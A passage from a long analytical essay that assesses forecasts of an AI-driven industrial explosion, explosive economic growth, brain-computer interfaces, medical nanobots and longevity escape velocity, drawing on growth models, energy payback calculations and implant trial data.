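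Production of a single item has grown even faster in past emergencies. Denain and Rivière calculate that US output of synthetic rubber and output of tanks each grew more than fourfold a year during the Second World War. But these industries took workers and materials from the rest of the economy. An industrial explosion would have to expand the suppliers as well.

### Better methods and faster energy

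In the third part of the series, Binder dropped the assumption that robots would work exactly as people do now. An automated company needs no offices, payroll department or drivers' cabs. Removing them brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months, even with construction delays included. Binder considers removing them the most reliable of the changes.

Automated factories could also use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so most of the machine's durability is wasted. Older methods could also help, because factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output. With free labour, the US economy of that year could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's. Combining such changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of between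 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

This estimate is much less certain than the first. Nobody has measured how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, so Binder used guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude for the upper limits. Delays also matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose equipment can produce its own worth *r* times a year, but each new piece takes *L* years to start work. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *re*<sup>−*gL*</sup>. With a six-month delay, raising *r* from 1 to 10 increases growth only from 0.7 to 2.65 a year.

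Energy is the tightest limit. If a power system takes *T* years to produce the energy needed to build another like it, the economy can't grow faster than 1/*T* a year. (A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note had already raised this point.) Binder calculated this payback time for each industry. The two longest were about 40 days for oil and gas extraction and about 30 days for electricity generation. If solar farms like today's replaced all fossil fuels, the payback time for electricity would rise to 1.6 years. This alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the other industries would lower the limit to 0.48.

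The fourth part of the series therefore estimates how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to make it if engineers designed it for that purpose. Binder's panel is a plastic film with two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and robots roll it out on the ground. It has to last only one year. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of about 40 watts, so it recovers that energy in about 28 hours.

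Adding batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises the payback time to about ten days. When Binder also includes the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, the doubling time is at least 16 days. Slow transport could stretch it to about a month.

The result is a maximum growth rate for one industry, and robots or chips might take much longer to double. The design also depends on parts that nobody has proved at scale. For example, researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Still, the design makes doubling within weeks a more specific claim than the fruit fly comparison does, because other engineers can check every layer and cable.

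Nanotechnology might not shorten the doubling time for energy by much. Batteries made by molecular machines would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds, and long power lines would still need a lot of metal. Binder thinks nanotechnology could bring the doubling time down to days only if the power were used where it was generated.

### What could slow it down

All these rates depend on machines being able to do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Grilo is right, and Binder largely agrees. The series describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, predictions that full automation won't happen, and says they may be correct.

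Even if machines could do nearly everything, the few tasks left to people might limit production. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. By then, Binder expects, someone will have automated the last task too. The arithmetic is right, but the growth depends on former drivers and accountants being able to learn whatever job was left, which might be repairing chip-making equipment.

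Chip production could limit growth even with full automation. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle, because making them is very complex and new factories take so long to start up. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for long delays by building more chip factories. But a shortage of chips can stop production even if they are a small share of the equipment. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that the problem might not show up in the model because chips are grouped into a larger industry. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce, which would help with motors and sensors more than with the AI itself.

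Oil would run short early, since Binder estimates that doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take 700 billion to a trillion of the roughly 1.5 trillion barrels that remain. Expanding them fivefold would take more oil than there is. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate. Binder calculates that an economy running on electricity instead, at emergency hours and the costs expected for 2030, would grow at 0.45 a year with solar panels and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power.

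These rates don't yet include construction delays or consumption, so the table's 0.70 for more expensive mining and energy is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The solar figure also assumes batteries that last four hours, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this isn't enough. Even without further delays, doubling would take about a year and a half at these rates.

Metals are less of a problem. Iron ore is plentiful. Copper mines would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne if the economy doubled in size and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

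The tables are in dollars, although machines need tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Prices don't affect the result. If steel cost twice as much, each machine would contain twice as many dollars of steel, but each steelworks would also produce twice as many, so the growth rate would stay the same. The problem is that each industry makes many different products, so a dollar of semiconductors might buy a simple switch or part of an advanced AI chip. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely. This is more convincing for steel and electricity than for electronics, which have also changed a lot since 2017.

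Governments could also forbid or restrict the robots. Binder expects this to delay an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than the rest. If two countries start with equal industry that doubles every year once growth begins, a two-year head start leaves one with four times as much as the other. However, a country that wanted to go ahead alone would need chips and the machines that make them, and the governments that control the few leading producers could slow everyone else down for years.

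## Growth economics: whether fast machine production ends scarcity

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do every job. Until then, output depends on how well cheap machine work can replace whatever stays scarce. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms raise the ratio of machine work to human work by σ percent.

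When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting cheaper. When σ is below 1, they use more of that input but spend a smaller share on it, because the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price. Economists call such inputs complements, and left and right shoes are an extreme case, with a σ of zero.

### Why infinite output of one task isn't enough

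Suppose a furniture company has two equally important tasks. Machines cut the parts and people assemble them. In the standard formula, the company's output is

*Y* = (½*M*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*H*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*M* is the amount of machine work and *H* the amount of human work. The table keeps *H* at 1 and shows total output as *M* rises. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *M* × *H*.)

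| Machine work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 1.35 | 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Infinite | 1.35 | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2/(1/*M* + 1/*H*). As *M* grows, 1/*M* approaches zero and output approaches 2*H*, so even infinite cutting only doubles the company's output, because assembly limits it.

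Computers have so far behaved more like the left-hand columns. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) found in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold since the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that firms now spend a smaller share on it even though they use far more. The data end before most of the recent surge in spending on AI chips, which could reverse the decline.

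### Six tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus used the same idea to work out what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were coming. The model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Labour is roughly fixed, while information capital gets more productive at a steady rate *h*.

If σ is above 1, information capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent, and output approaches *ce*<sup>*ht*</sup>*K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *c* is a constant. People invest a fixed share *s* of output, so capital grows at the rate *sce*<sup>*ht*</sup> (ignoring wear and tear). That rate itself rises exponentially, so growth is double exponential, as in Kurzweil's formula for computing. The growth rate has no ceiling, but output is finite on every date, so Nordhaus set a threshold for a singularity at growth of more than 20 percent a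 year. If σ is below 1, information capital's share shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing.

Even when σ is above 1, growth can take decades to become explosive. In Nordhaus's simulation, where σ is 1.25 and information capital improves by 10 percent a year, it takes about 70 years.

The table lists the six tests in Nordhaus's 2017 draft, which used US data up to about 2015, and their results. The version published in 2021 reached the same tentative conclusion, that the singularity is not near. Summaries count the tests differently, partly because the tests changed between versions. According to a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the published paper also tests for very cheap capital and faster wage growth, which are not in the draft's table, and finds neither.

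| Prediction | What the data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
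| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising overall, though the share of computer equipment had slipped | Positive |
| Statisticians are missing rapid productivity growth | No broad speed-up in the industries that use information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to see when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in the simulation. Capital's share of income would get there around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century. These dates assume that the trends continue at their old pace. The theory predicts that they will speed up, so if it is right, the dates are too late. The data were least clear on the elasticity, which matters most in the model.

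Nordhaus also checked whether consumers would speed up growth by shifting their spending towards fast-improving products. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest had slightly lost share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Some of these statistics have since changed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. In July 2026 it rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. Computer equipment's share of the capital stock had recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s, and electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual, but output and productivity growth showed no break from the past.

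The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. They are less striking than they sound, because the method compares recent data with a trend held flat after 2010. A series can therefore earn a strong rating just by rising at its old pace, as both of these did.

The Lab dropped the test that compares capital with output because it is unclear whether the ratio of capital to output should rise or fall. Once machines do most of the work, each one may produce more and more, which would lower the ratio. This uncertainty weakens one of Nordhaus's negative findings.

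One of the new indicators measures something close to closure. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up paying for capital rather than labour, counting every supplier in the chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making electronics without human work at any stage. The share has been flat or falling slightly.

### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti started from the history of automation. In their model, all production requires a fixed set of essential tasks, and a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. For the elasticity between labour and capital, one research review supports 0.3, other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7, and Nordhaus found a value near 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than this one, because firms can also respond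 to prices by automating more tasks.

They then divided the growth of US productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any gains that affect all tasks equally. From 1950 to 2023, productivity in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 3.6 by the average capital share of 0.35 gives about 1.3, and adding the baseline of −0.1 gives about 1.2.

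Almost all the growth therefore came from using fast-improving machines instead of slowly improving people. It also depended on giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth would not have happened.

These results depend on the share of tasks firms had automated in each decade, which no official statistic measures. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one. The tool estimated that the automated share across private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. The instructions for the car industry still refer to "the fraction of farms"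 that had automated each task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture.

The results depend heavily on the AI tool's answers. If firms had automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the data would barely show that machines had improved faster.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model, so that automation helps produce the ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in the model rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with steady 2 percent growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent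 by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The figures changed between drafts. The February abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, put the gap between machines and people at 5 percentage points or more, and the March draft reduced it to 3. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, raised the growth rates for the first scenario by about 0.1 points. The second scenario changed more, with growth of 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

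Growth explodes in this model if Φ, the strength of the loop from ideas to automation to output and back to research, is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 2.06 for the computer scenario and 0.95 for the historical one. Because the inputs are uncertain and 0.95 is so close to 1, the economy could be on either side of the threshold. Even at 0.95, if the population kept growing by 1 percent a year, growth would eventually settle at 0.95 × 1/(1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year, though getting there would take a very long time.

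A simpler calculation shows how much the weak links limit output. Suppose AI could do an infinite amount of all office and other cognitive work, which earns about a third of US income. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by only about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti report 18). This assumes that the displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, twice as many people would be doing those jobs, and the same formula would give a one-off gain of about 48 percent, which is still far from abundance.

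### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021) observed in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but that over the longer record of the past 10,000 years, growth in world output has sped up enormously. The proposed explanation for this acceleration is the feedback loop between population and invention behind von Foerster's forecast. The loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children.

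AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers. If labour and capital both double, output doubles even with unchanged technology. If the extra workers also improve the technology, output more than doubles, so each round of growth is faster than the last. In its favour, the theory explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. However, figures for world output over most of those 10,000 years are rough reconstructions, and a pattern in them can't be used to predict when AI workers will be able to replace people.

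The economist Robin Hanson modelled computers replacing human workers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first take only the few jobs they do best and make human workers more valuable in the rest. Eventually they become cheap enough to do most jobs. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as before, and wages can fall as quickly as the price of computers.

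Newer models produce explosive growth even when tasks are complements. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at each task by learning from data that the economy produces. More data alone, or more machines alone, would give only finite growth, but each increases the other, so output becomes infinite in finite time. Nordhaus's model needs an elasticity of substitution above 1 for runaway growth, but this one doesn't, because machines eventually become good enough to replace people in every task.

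Companies can't expand overnight, so *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, makes it expensive to build computing capacity and other equipment quickly. It also includes research that improves hardware and software. Users can change the assumptions about technology, investment and delays, so the model is better suited to finding out which assumptions matter than to producing a single forecast.

### The last few tasks

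The two sides mostly disagree about how soon machines will be able to do everything, since even in Jones and Tonetti's model output explodes if they can. Suppose machines do unlimited amounts of every task except a share *u*, which people still do. If people are equally good at all the remaining tasks and all move into them, the model's ceiling on output is proportional to (1/*u*)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>. At σ = 0.3, cutting *u* from 19 percent, the estimate for 2023, to 5 percent raises the ceiling about sevenfold. Cutting it to 1 percent instead raises the ceiling 67-fold, and at zero there is no ceiling.

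Automating most tasks can make a society very rich, but runaway growth requires automating the last ones too. The lunar factory had the same problem with the last parts it had to import. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably still do for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that this disagreement persists because nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate stock of AI research, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves tractors. Coey suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and letting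 machines help people with the tasks that people still do.

These changes would all speed up growth, but by an unknown amount. Companies have always had reasons to remove bottlenecks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects some of that effort. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

A July 2026 reply on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030. On this view, the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. The reply also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI that can learn many different tasks.

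The objection about the data is fair, but the 2030 date is much weaker. It extends METR's results on software tasks to physical work, where robots also need good hands and years of factory building. The elasticity still matters when robots replace people, because energy or chips would become the limiting input and the same formula would apply to them. Growth could still be explosive, but its rate would depend on how quickly industry can expand its scarcest input.

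### What would stay scarce

Explosive growth would make manufactured goods very cheap, but the promised abundance would also have to end material want. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. A rough check gives a similar figure. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and about a quarter of its output at market prices, so bringing everyone up to the American average would take about six times today's output, and bringing everyone up to twice that average would take about twelve times.

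Output grows tenfold in about nine years at 30 percent annual growth, compared with 93 years at 2.5 percent. A tenfold increase is therefore possible without infinite growth or atomic manufacturing, but whether it comes within one working life depends on which side is right in the dispute about the last few tasks.

Raw materials would get harder to find, though robots could mine poorer ores and recycle more. Land is a stricter limit. Robots could make houses very cheap to build, but they couldn't fit everyone's house on the same beach. If a family no longer has to spend $30,000 a year on manufactured goods, it can offer that money for a better location. Its neighbours can do the same, so much of the saving may end up with landowners. Taller buildings and faster transport would give more people access to good locations, but the best ones would still be scarce.

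Faster production can't make status abundant either. A machine can copy a rare watch, but the copies make it less rare, and not everyone can rank in the top tenth.

Human attention is limited by the number of people and the hours in a day. AI could teach children or keep patients company, and many people might prefer it. Others will want a human teacher, nurse or musician because that person is human. Jones expects people to keep valuing human art, music and sport. These services could take up most spending in a rich economy, which would hold down measured growth even while factories multiplied.

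In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that growth would leave people with the problem of how to fill their leisure. Almost a century later, Nordhaus saw no sign that people had had enough goods or leisure. Cheap production could end material want by ending hunger and bad housing, even if people still wished for more.

### Who gets the output

What people can buy depends on their income as well as on prices. If prices fall by 90 percent but a worker's wage falls by 95 percent, the worker can buy only half as much as before. Someone with no income can't buy anything at any price above zero.

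Competition from robots could push wages down that far. If Binder's $30,000 robot works 8,000 hours a year for five years, it costs 75 cents an hour, plus power, repairs and computing. A person who does the same work at the same speed can't charge much more than that, and may not be able to live on it.

Yet in Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80. Capital ends up with almost all the income, but output grows so fast that labour's tiny share is worth more and more. This model differs in treating labour as a distinct input that machines can replace only imperfectly. Jones makes the same distinction between jobs. AI reads scans, but radiologists do many other things, and both their numbers and their pay have risen. A driver's job is mostly driving, so a self-driving car can replace the driver completely.

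If machines can do everything, income goes to the people who own the machines, the land and the energy. Most people own little of these and live mainly by selling their labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that this shift would strain political systems that distribute income largely through jobs.

Governments could share the gains. If output per person rose tenfold, a 10 percent tax on that output, divided equally, would give everyone an income equal to today's average output per person. Jones points out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal and would have far more to redistribute, though the transition might be hard.

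The tax would have to fall on something that people pay for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) discusses Kurzweil's argument that official statistics miss most of the value of free digital services. If the benefits of AI come mainly as free services, people will be better off in ways that don't help them pay rent, and governments will have little extra income to tax.

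Redistribution also tends to stop at national borders. In a model by Latham-Proença (2026), the falling cost of automation speeds up growth everywhere, but poorer economies follow the richest ones after a fixed delay. As growth accelerates, the same delay means a wider gap in income. A country whose exports depend on cheap labour could lose its export income before it had automated factories of its own to tax.

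## Evidence on merging people with machines

The prediction that people will merge with machines is a medical one, and the evidence for it comes from a few hundred patients and from laboratory animals. Abundance doesn't depend on it, because automated factories could make people rich without changing their bodies or minds.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that simple brain–computer interfaces will affect daily life within about a decade, much as smartphones do today. He expects people to connect the upper parts of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and reasoning, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The artificial part of a mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, a step toward the millions-fold gain predicted for 2045.

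According to *Robots in your veins*, Rich's review of the book, robots called nanobots would travel to the brain through capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels, to make the connection. Kurzweil also expects "longevity escape velocity" by 2030. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) explains this as medicine adding more than a year to lifespans for every year that passes.

A link between a brain and a machine has to reach the neurons, read their signals and send signals back, without overheating the brain or damaging it over decades. It also needs software that can turn the brain's signals into thoughts.

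### Implants in people

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people who received long-term implants in clinical trials between 1998 and 2023. The total has since grown quickly. By November 2026, about 120 people in China had lived with an implant for more than a month, according to 澎湃新闻's news report *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). Elon Musk's company Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Synchron, which threads its device through a vein instead of opening the skull, had reached 10 people by November 2025, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026).

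| Implant | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | On the membrane around the brain | 8 | 14 commercial patients, plus trials |
| Beinao-1 | On the same membrane | 128 | More than 40 |
| StairMed | In the cortex | 64 in the first version | 42 |
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 |
| Synchron | In a vein beside the cortex | 16 | 10 |

China's regulator approved NEO in March 2026, making it the first implant of this kind on sale anywhere. The implant controls a glove that helps people with spinal injuries grasp things. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* reports that after 12 months, 81.3 percent of trial participants could use their arms significantly better even without external help. In the United States, Neuralink received permission in November 2026 for a pivotal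 trial in people with ALS, a paralysing disease. Companies use pivotal trials to seek approval.

These implants mostly restore part of a lost ability. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024, as Vance recounts in *The Merge*. Within months he could control a cursor at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's engineers using a mouse. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A team at the University of California, Davis later got 97.5 percent of words right, at about 32 words a minute.

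Some implants have lasted for years. Xing and colleagues describe a Dutch woman with ALS who used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control eventually became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault. Arbaugh's implant slowed much sooner, because most of its threads pulled out of his brain within weeks. Neuralink restored the lost speed by changing the software.

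The safety record of brain implants is fairly good for people who have much to gain from them. In the American BrainGate trials, 14 people had implants for an average of 872 days. Doctors linked 68 medical problems to the device, about half of them skin problems around the incision or the connector. Six of the 68 were serious. But electrodes that surgeons removed from three people after roughly three to six years had damaged coatings and tips. A healthy person would gain less from an implant than someone who can't speak, and would have to keep it for decades.

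Sending signals into the brain is less advanced than reading them. Xing and colleagues report on five people whose implants stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch for two to ten years. The implants produced sensations of touch, which are far simpler to convey than ideas. The person with ten years of use could still feel the artificial touches, although the current needed to produce a sensation had gradually risen on average.

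### Reaching 16 billion neurons

The human cortex contains about 16 billion neurons. *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* reports that an electrode can tell neurons apart only if they are within about 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of it. A sphere with that radius has a volume of about 0.0005 cubic millimetres, and the cortex has a volume of roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres, so covering the cortex would take about a billion recording sites. Most of the volume of today's devices is support and wiring, and adding more of either would injure more tissue.

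The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially, mostly in animals. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) cites a doubling time of 7.4 years for electrodes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) used data since 1990 and found doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which a microscope records neurons that glow when active. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest recordings at several thousand neurons with electrodes and about a million with imaging in mice. The table starts from 5,000 neurons for electrodes and a million for imaging in 2025.

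| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Reaches 16 billion in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, older estimate | 7.4 years | 21.6 | 2185 |
| Electrodes, newer estimate | 5.2 years | 21.6 | 2137 |
| Imaging | 1.6 years | 14 | 2047 |
| Electrodes, at the pace needed for 2040 | 8 months | 21.6 | 2040 |

The imaging method is poorly suited to people, so the imaging date supports Kurzweil less than it seems to. The method usually requires genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull. Even then, Zanichelli and colleagues note that a common type of microscope can image only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's brain. The human cortex is two to four millimetres thick, and much of it lies in folds.

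None of these dates is very reliable. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have diversified. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings used one family of probes, so a single invention has shaped the recent trend, and another could speed it up. A link might also work with far fewer neurons. If 1 percent were enough, the newer electrode trend would reach that number in about 2103.

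Heat is a harder constraint. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that an implant must not warm the surrounding tissue by more than about 1°C, which limits a device of a few cubic centimetres to about 70 milliwatts. A safety margin and the device's other functions leave about 10 milliwatts for sending data. Neuralink's implant produces about 200 million bits per second, but its Bluetooth link can send only about a million per second on 10 milliwatts. The implant therefore has to discard most of what it records.

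Recording all 16 billion neurons in the cortex, at 4,000 samples a second and 12 bits a sample, would produce roughly 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits per second. Sen and colleagues hope that wireless links will eventually use a trillionth of a joule per bit, at most a hundredth of what today's links use. Even at that efficiency, sending all the data would take about 770 watts, while the brain itself gives off only about 20.

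The same links would need much less power if each device sent only a 34-bit label, enough to identify one neuron among 16 billion, whenever its neuron fired. If neurons fired once a second on average, the links would need about half a watt, not counting the power to detect the signals. So heat from the links rules out sending all the raw data, but not connecting to every neuron.

### From signals to thoughts

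More data from the brain may not let a person think or communicate faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people typing, speaking or playing games make choices at only about 10 bits per second. This rate includes a typist's choice of key but not how hard they press it. Neuralink's implant already records data at 20 million times this rate. According to Jiang, extra electrodes make decoding more reliable, but speed is then limited by how quickly a person forms and confirms intentions.

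Jiang accepts that people may have a faster inner stream of ideas that speech and hands hold back. Nobody knows whether they do, because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Kurzweil could also reply that the extra thinking would happen in the computers, and a person wouldn't have to say it aloud. But people can already use a phone to send a question to a powerful computer and get back an answer. To count as merger, the computer would have to take part in the person's own thinking. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves, which suggests how many channels this might take.

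Decoding speech is also much easier than decoding thought in general. Researchers can ask a patient to try to say a known sentence, record the brain activity and train software on thousands of such pairs. They can't do this for a half-formed idea, because there is no known sentence to pair with the recording. They have since used similar methods on speech that people only imagine. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that a Neuralink trial plays imagined words in the voice a patient had before falling ill.

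A skill sent into the brain would also have to fit the person receiving it. For piano playing, Jiang's example, a pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and past practice, which differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the person would probably still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts would be easier to transfer than physical skills.

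### Robots in the blood

Almost every neuron in the brain lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary, so a device in the blood could get close without cutting through tissue. But capillaries are only 5 to 10 micrometres wide, and the device would have to be small enough not to block them.

Real medical microrobots are mostly either much larger or much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots. Doctors use magnets to steer cameras the size of a large pill after patients swallow them. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich reported using magnets outside the body to steer drug-filled gel capsules, about the size of a large grain of sand, through the blood vessels of pigs while tracking them by X-ray. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, attached antibiotic particles to algae, which swim without a manufactured motor, and put them into the lungs of mice with pneumonia. All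 the treated mice survived, while untreated mice died within three days.

Two other devices from 2025 come closer to what Kurzweil describes. Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light from outside powered them to stimulate nearby neurons. The devices don't record brain activity. At Cornell University, Alyosha Molnar's group made an implant about 300 micrometres long that recorded from a mouse's brain and transmitted the signals as light for more than a year, but it is far too big to fit through a capillary.

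A nanobot would have to do both jobs, and also communicate through the skull and stay in place for years. None of these devices copies itself, whereas Rich describes Kurzweil's robots as self-replicating and made of diamond-like material. Richard Jones's doubts about rigid nanomachines apply to machines like that. Soft devices or ones carried by living cells could avoid some of those problems. Sarkar's experiment suggests that the blood route is possible, but it doesn't support a date in the 2030s.

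### Living longer

Life expectancy in the United States was 79.0 years in 2024, up from 78.9 a decade earlier. In the longest-lived countries, it rose by about six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, or less than three months a year. Much of the earlier progress came from saving children, which doesn't help someone who is already 65. Americans aged 65 could expect to live another 17.6 years in 2000 and 19.7 in 2024, a gain of about one month a year.

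Death rates give a more exact test of escape velocity. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so it rises about 9 percent a year. To stop a person's risk from rising, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year, indefinitely. In rich countries, death rates have usually fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year.

Kurzweil expects AI to find the treatments, but as The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* points out, people would still have to test them. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that between 2011 and 2020 only 7.9 percent of drugs that entered human trials were approved, and approval took an average of 10.5 years from the first trial. At that pace, a drug that entered its first trial today would reach patients in 2037.

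Some of that time is paperwork, recruitment and money, which better planning could reduce. The rest depends on how long patients' health takes to change. If *h* is the death rate on a drug divided by the death rate on a placebo, a trial that splits people equally between the two needs about 31/(ln *h*)² deaths for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth, that is about 630 deaths. If 10,000 people of around 70 take part and 2 percent of those on the placebo die each year, it takes three and a half years for that many deaths to occur, however fast computers are.

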